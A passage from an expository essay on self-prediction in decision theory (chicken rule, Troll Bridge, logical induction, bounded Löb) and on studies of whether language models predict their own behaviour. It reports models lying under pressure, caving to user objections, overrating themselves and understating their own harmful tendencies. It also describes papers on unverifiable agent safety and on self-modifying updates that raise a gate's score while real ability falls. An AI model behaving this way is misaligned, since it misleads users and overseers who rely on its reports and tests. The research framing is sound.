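The chicken rule keeps S from predicting the agent's choice, but anyone who assumes that S is sound can use this reasoning to predict it. If S is Peano arithmetic, for instance, standard set theory should be strong enough. S itself cannot complete the argument because it cannot prove its own soundness.

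*Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* argues that spurious proofs can still arise from facts that are merely correlated with the choice, but this objection does not work against Slepnev's agent. Suppose an agent always pictures the number 5 just before it takes the $5, and 10 just before it takes the $10. Brain scans might prove that it will picture only 5, without first proving what it will take. Assuming that it takes the $10 then leads to a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. But if S proves that Slepnev's agent will picture only 5, and that it would picture 10 if it took the $10, then S also proves that it does not take the $10, and the chicken rule applies.

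The objection does matter for a prover that doesn't derive every consequence of what it has proved. Garrabrant's example is a prover that proves "I take 5 and 1+1=2" but never proves "I take 5". It could use the longer statement to complete a Löbian argument without triggering the rule.

In Benson-Tilsen's model, the agent gets the effect of the chicken rule by starting every list with an infinite payoff. If arithmetic proved that the agent does not take some action, the agent would record infinity for that action. It would then take an action recorded as yielding infinity, but no action does, so arithmetic would be unsound. Benson-Tilsen proves that the only way to guarantee the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, is to start every list with infinity or with the highest possible payoff. The second option can leave the agent some self-knowledge. If $10 is the highest possible payoff,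 arithmetic can still prove that the agent takes it.

The theorem covers only simple agents of this type. Benson-Tilsen is dissatisfied with the rule because the agent seems to be "deliberately sabotaging its own self-knowledge". He also doubts whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule.

The protection does not extend to reasoning about other agents. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of a program that always chooses "low" when "high", "medium" and "low" yield 3, 2 and 1. A method that first searches for an option that provably yields 3 may check "medium" before "high". Arithmetic proves that the program does not choose "medium", so it also proves that if the program chooses "medium", the payoff is 3. The method then wrongly identifies "medium" as the program's best option.

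### Learning by random exploration

For an agent that uses probabilities, the nearest equivalent of the chicken rule is to immediately take any action it assigns probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that in one formal framework, this may raise that action's probability only to an infinitesimal amount. Demski and Garrabrant consider random exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small probability. An agent that explores once in a hundred rounds of the five-and-ten problem will sometimes take the $10, and can learn from experience that doing so earns $10.

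The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that whenever the agent is too sure of its action, it should take a different one, which amounts to a chicken rule for small probabilities.

Garrabrant notes that an agent that explores may do something it cannot undo, such as shutting itself off. Exploration can also teach the agent the wrong lesson, because the same action can have different results depending on whether others can predict it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. If the agent steals only through random exploration, the theft may go well for it, because the interviewer can't predict the theft or may excuse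 it as a one-off. But if the agent concludes that stealing is a good policy and adopts it, the interviewer will see this in the code and not hire the agent.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and random exploration also have a more surprising weakness. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents an example credited to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the simplest version, the reason is bad if arithmetic, the agent's proof system, is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying 0. The agent crosses if arithmetic proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise stays. Because it looks for the best payoff first, the original spurious proofs do not mislead it.

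1. Suppose arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if arithmetic also proves that crossing yields 10.
3. The payoff can't be both, so arithmetic proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But the agent crosses because of a proof, and arithmetic can verify that proof, so it also proves that the agent crosses. Arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
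5. So if arithmetic proves that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves it.

The agent doesn't cross. Demski accepts this as a reasonable choice for an agent that acts only on proof, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. He objects to the agent's certainty that crossing would be a disaster, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

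Even an agent that weighs probabilities refuses to cross. Demski gives it a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns crossing probability zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing yields −10, it would never choose to cross for the expected payoff, so it could cross only through the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem then makes the agent certain that crossing yields −10. The agent would still refuse if the loss from the explosion were only 0.000001, although crossing would then be worthwhile with a chance of success above about one in ten million.

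Adding exploration does not help if the troll also punishes exploratory crossings. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that one kind of learning agent may cross safely for a long time and then stop permanently when it discovers the Löbian argument. A learner that relies only on trial and error does not have this problem. If it starts out expecting crossing to be good, it keeps crossing.

Some readers doubted that the agent's reasoning was a mistake. One pointed out that if an agent that crosses only on proof does cross, it must have proved itself consistent, and by Gödel's theorem it is then inconsistent. Demski largely accepts this for the agent that requires proof, but not for the one that could take a calculated risk. Another reader suggested that the reasoning is correct for an observer who sees the agent start to cross, but that the agent should not use it to decide. That seems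 right, though it leaves open how to separate the two kinds of reasoning. The example is very artificial, since the troll has to punish the agent for its reasons, and Demski does not expect such cases to be common.

### What the example is for

The agent can easily take the $10 by ignoring its own code, treating its action as a free input to the universe, and reading off the payoffs. Demski agrees that this solves the five-and-ten problem. But ignoring the code becomes a problem if other parts of the world depend on it.

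Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent varies its own action while holding the copy's fixed, defecting always looks better by 1, so both defect and get 1. An agent that can prove the two actions must match compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. Many decision theorists think defecting is rational even here, but anyone who wants the agent to cooperate needs one that can reason about its own code without being misled by spurious proofs.

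Demski and Garrabrant say they are not worried that intelligent machines will have trouble inferring their own actions. They use agents that know their own actions to show that it is unclear what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. People seem to handle this well enough. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might imagine that she would have to be blind to take the $5. The thought is absurd but harmless, because she still takes the $10.

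The five-and-ten problem therefore does not show that self-prediction is impossible. The agent that takes the $5 can correctly prove in advance that it will do so. Slepnev's agent cannot prove which bill it will take, but only because its designer added a rule that prevents such a proof.

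## Programs with limited time, and language models that predict themselves

The halting problem is undecidable because programs may run forever. An agent that must act within a fixed number of steps always stops, provided that failing to answer in time counts as a choice. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, gives the example of a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee by a certain moment. A computer with more time can run such an agent's program up to the deadline to see what it does, so Turing's theorem does not rule out predicting it. But diagonal arguments also limit how fast a predictor can be, and an agent that predicts itself has to finish before its own deadline.

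### An agent with 1,000 steps

Suppose an agent must act within 1,000 steps and tries to predict its action by simulating itself exactly. It needs 10 steps to start the simulation and 10 at the end to turn the prediction into an action, which leaves 980 for the simulation. Even on the optimistic assumption that each simulated step takes only one real step, the simulation reaches at most step 980 of the agent's run. The agent chooses in its last 10 steps, so the simulation stops too early to show the choice. Increasing the budget to 2,000 steps does not help, because the simulated agent also gets 2,000 steps and chooses later.

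An outside computer with 5,000 steps could finish the simulation. It could even predict a contrary program that has only 1,000 steps. If that program tries to run the outside computer's method on itself, it runs out of time and takes its default action, which the outside computer predicts. As in Lewis and Richardson's reply to Scriven, the outcome depends on which side has more computing time.

The general form of this limit is the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. Let t(n) be a time limit for inputs of length n. For reasonable limits and a standard type of machine, if another limit g(n) grows faster than t(n) · log t(n), then some yes-or-no problem can be solved within g(n) but not within t(n).

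Lloyd applies the proof to agents by numbering all the programs that answer yes or no and treating a failure to answer within the time limit T as "no". Suppose a method could predict every program's answer to every question within T. Nayakar and Srikanth's contrary program, which gives the opposite of what the method predicts for program k on question k, would then also be on the list, because reversing an answer takes almost no time. Given its own number, it would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any method that predicts all the programs must therefore sometimes take longer than T.

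Lloyd's proof shows only that a method for predicting every agent is slow for some of them. It doesn't support his conclusion that anyone who wants to predict our decisions must, on average, do at least as much computing as we do. For example, suppose an agent spends 900 steps calculating digits of π, ignores the result and goes left. A predictor that reads the last line of its code can predict it almost immediately. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that astronomers use a similar shortcut when they predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. Krumm and Müller conjecture that for most programs, a universal computer can only reproduce the output by some form of step-by-step simulation, but they could not prove it.

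Agents can also use shortcuts to predict themselves. An agent with 1,000 steps could choose its action by step 300, store the choice, and use the remaining steps to plan what to do afterwards. It would then know its action long before taking it.

### A sentence about its own probability

An agent without time to compute an exact answer may still be able to estimate probabilities. An ideal Bayesian reasoner is a poor model of such an agent because it already knows all the consequences of its beliefs. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves those probabilities over time. For example, if it has no quick way to calculate a distant digit of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of about 10 percent.

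"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning by comparison with a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement. A reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no efficiently computable trading strategy that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices.

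Some statements are about the prices themselves. For each day n, let χₙ be the sentence "on day n, the reasoner gives this sentence a probability below 1/2". If the price on day n is 40 cents, the sentence is true, so buying a share earns 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is false, so selling a share earns 60 cents. A trader who noticed the pattern could repeat this every day, so a logical inductor has to learn to keep the price very close to 50 cents. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states the general result that if the sentence has a threshold of p instead of 1/2, its probability converges to p.

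A trader who could react to the exact price would still make money, because the sentence is true at 49.99 cents and false at 50.01. The definition excludes such traders by requiring every trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that they are almost the same at both prices. Reflective oracles depend on a similar restriction. But each χₙ is either true or false, whereas the contrary machine T acted at random, so the logical inductor's 50 percent is right only as a long-run frequency.

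Many claims about the reasoner's own beliefs are easier to judge. According to *Logical Induction*, if each sentence in a series claims that some statement will have a probability above 0.7 on a given day, the reasoner learns to judge those sentences accurately. Its algorithm is computable, unlike any reflective oracle. However, Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently, and the theorems describe what happens eventually, with poor guarantees about how soon.

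### Löb's theorem with a limit on proof length

The agent in the five-and-ten problem took the $5 because it found a spurious proof after a long search. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) shows that limiting the length of proofs is not enough alone to prevent this.

Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let □ₖP mean that P has a proof of at most k characters. If a suitable formal system proves that, for all k, □ₖp(k) implies p(k), then by Critch's theorem it also proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The theorem also covers other length limits that grow fast enough with k. The proofs for particular values of k can be short because they reuse one general proof and only fill in the number, which takes seven digits for a million.

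Critch's main example is FairBot, a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other and k is large enough, both find the proof and cooperate. This follows from the theorem because if there is a short enough proof that FairBot cooperates with its copy, then it does cooperate, which is the condition the theorem requires. One would expect both searches to fail, since each program's choice seems to depend on the other's, and Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists got this wrong at first. FairBots also cooperate when their programs differ in irrelevant ways, whereas an agent that cooperates only with exact copies of itself does not.

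Critch's theorem can also replace Löb's in the earlier argument about the five-and-ten problem, if the agent checks all proofs of up to k characters. So for every k above some threshold, the agent takes the $5.

Few real agents could check every proof up to a useful length. An alphabet of 50 characters allows about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of 100 characters, so a practical program has to choose which proofs to check. Whether it finds a spurious proof depends on how it searches.

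### What language models know about their own behaviour

Language models are bounded programs that can answer questions about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), they counted a model as introspecting if it predicted itself better than another model could with the same information. Their trained models passed this test. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection from Song and colleagues that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction beyond this effect of similarity.

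Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a larger test with nine sets of tasks that measure behaviour such as lying under pressure or giving up a correct answer when a user objects. The 12 systems they tested included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without a reasoning phase. They measured how often each system showed the behaviour under different conditions, then asked the system to predict those rates. A correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rates would be perfect, and 0 would mean that the predictions did not help identify which conditions had higher rates.

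| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its measured results in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
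| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. A different model, given the same record of measured results, predicted the tested model's behaviour better than the tested model did, with a correlation of 0.28 against 0.19. On some tasks, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so the result was not simply due to all models behaving alike. The models did answer differently about themselves when given only a description, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

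In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict which questions they will get right. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on the same record of Llama's successes and failures on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent. But Llama gets about 78.3 percent of the questions right, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. These results give no sign that Llama predicts itself better than Qwen does, but they are a weak test because neither model had learned much by this measure.

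Other experiments suggest that models have some information about themselves. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Another model then predicted the first model's decision about a slightly different patient. The paper reports the share of prediction errors that the explanations removed. Raising accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for example, removes 30 percent of the errors. For the GPT-5 family, the model's own explanations removed 35.9 percent of the errors, against 31.7 percent for explanations from outside models that had made the same decision. This advantage was between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points in all five families tested. Part of it may come from access to the model's written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce any, also had an advantage.

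*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes another positive result, in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different attributes. The weights the models later reported correlated at about 0.5 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Models without this training could not guess the weights. However, the training may have taught the models facts about their preferences, which they could then recall without observing how they made a decision.

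The answer to Binder and colleagues' question therefore depends on the task. Models sometimes have a small advantage in predicting themselves, but it often disappears when another model gets the same data.

### Are these diagonal failures?

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try. All the models overestimated their success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning phase for this experiment, because a model could otherwise solve the task before estimating its chance of success.

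In a second experiment, each model was offered nine contracts in a row. An accepted contract earned the model $1 if it succeeded and lost it $1 if it failed. The tasks were chosen so that each model could solve about half of them. The models saw the results of the contracts they accepted, but at the ninth offer they still expected to succeed more than half the time. Some of them did make more money by accepting fewer contracts.

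These errors look like ordinary lack of knowledge. The models are overconfident, describe themselves too favourably, and rely on general ideas about AI systems. In most of the experiments, a model makes its prediction in one conversation and acts in another, so, as in the sealed envelope case, it can't read the prediction and then do the opposite. Where a model does see its own forecast, as with the work contracts, it has no reason to prove the forecast wrong. Much of the behaviour can also be predicted by other means, as the correlation of 0.53 shows.

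One finding does involve a fixed point. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, and the training changed the behaviour it was meant to teach them about. Llama-3.3-70B's measured readiness to say yes changed about five times as much as Gemma-4-31B's. Llama's self-description was therefore partly about the model before training, while Gemma came close to a fixed point after one round. This resembles voters reacting to a forecast more than it resembles a contrary program, because nothing pushes the new behaviour away from the prediction.

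They also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used. Llama's accuracy at predicting details of its next answer, such as the second word, rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the correlation between its reports about itself and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. A diagonal obstacle would not explain why one kind of self-prediction improved so much more than the other.

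An experiment could separate the two kinds of failure by instructing a model to announce whether it will print "red" or "blue" and then print the other word. If the model follows the instructions, its announcement will be false, as with Ismael's box, so this test measures only whether it follows instructions. A second copy of the model should therefore predict the printed word from the same instructions, without showing its prediction to the first copy. If the second copy is usually right, the first copy's false announcements are due to the instructions rather than an inability to predict the word.

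The experimenter could also ask the model for the probability that it will print "red", and tell it to print "red" if its answer is below 50 percent and "blue" otherwise. No answer is accurate, but 50 percent has the smallest error. A model that answered 50 percent would be handling the problem much as a logical inductor does.

### Computability limits in recent papers on AI agents

Several recent papers use the halting problem, or proofs like it, to argue that AI agents have unavoidable limits. *Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) considers how far ahead an agent can predict a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is ε, the largest acceptable error is δ, and errors grow at rate λ, predictions become useless after about (1/λ) · ln(δ/(Cε)), where C is a constant. If C is 1, λ is 1 per day, and δ is a thousand times ε, this is about seven days.

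Ganguly argues that no agent can calculate its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment, but only sketches a proof, connecting the question to the halting problem without showing how an answer to one would settle the other. Even if the claim is true, it rules out only a single method that works for all environments, and Ganguly's formula still gives an estimate for a given system whose λ is known. Ganguly also suggests that such limits may explain why language models make more errors in long chains of reasoning, but presents this as an illustration, without empirical evidence.

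Franco and Gershenson (2026) prove in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that any algorithm for predicting whether agents will run a dangerous program is wrong about some agent. The proof does not determine whether the algorithm is right about a given agent.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study AI systems that propose changes to themselves. An automatic gate, such as a set of tests, accepts or rejects each proposed version. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any gate, they construct a program that performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The theorem shows that every gate is wrong about some possible proposal, but not that it will be wrong about the particular version someone submits.

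Moser and colleagues also show how time limits remove the problem. If a version succeeds only by finishing a task within T steps, and the gate has to consider only a limited number of versions, the gate can run them all. This takes more than T steps, so a version that runs the gate cannot finish in time and fails the task. The agent with 1,000 steps faced the same obstacle.

The guarantee covers only what the gate measures. In one of their constructions, adapted here to ten tasks, a program solves all ten but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one more task but unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. The gate accepts every update. This happens even though none of the programs refers to itself or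 to the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.
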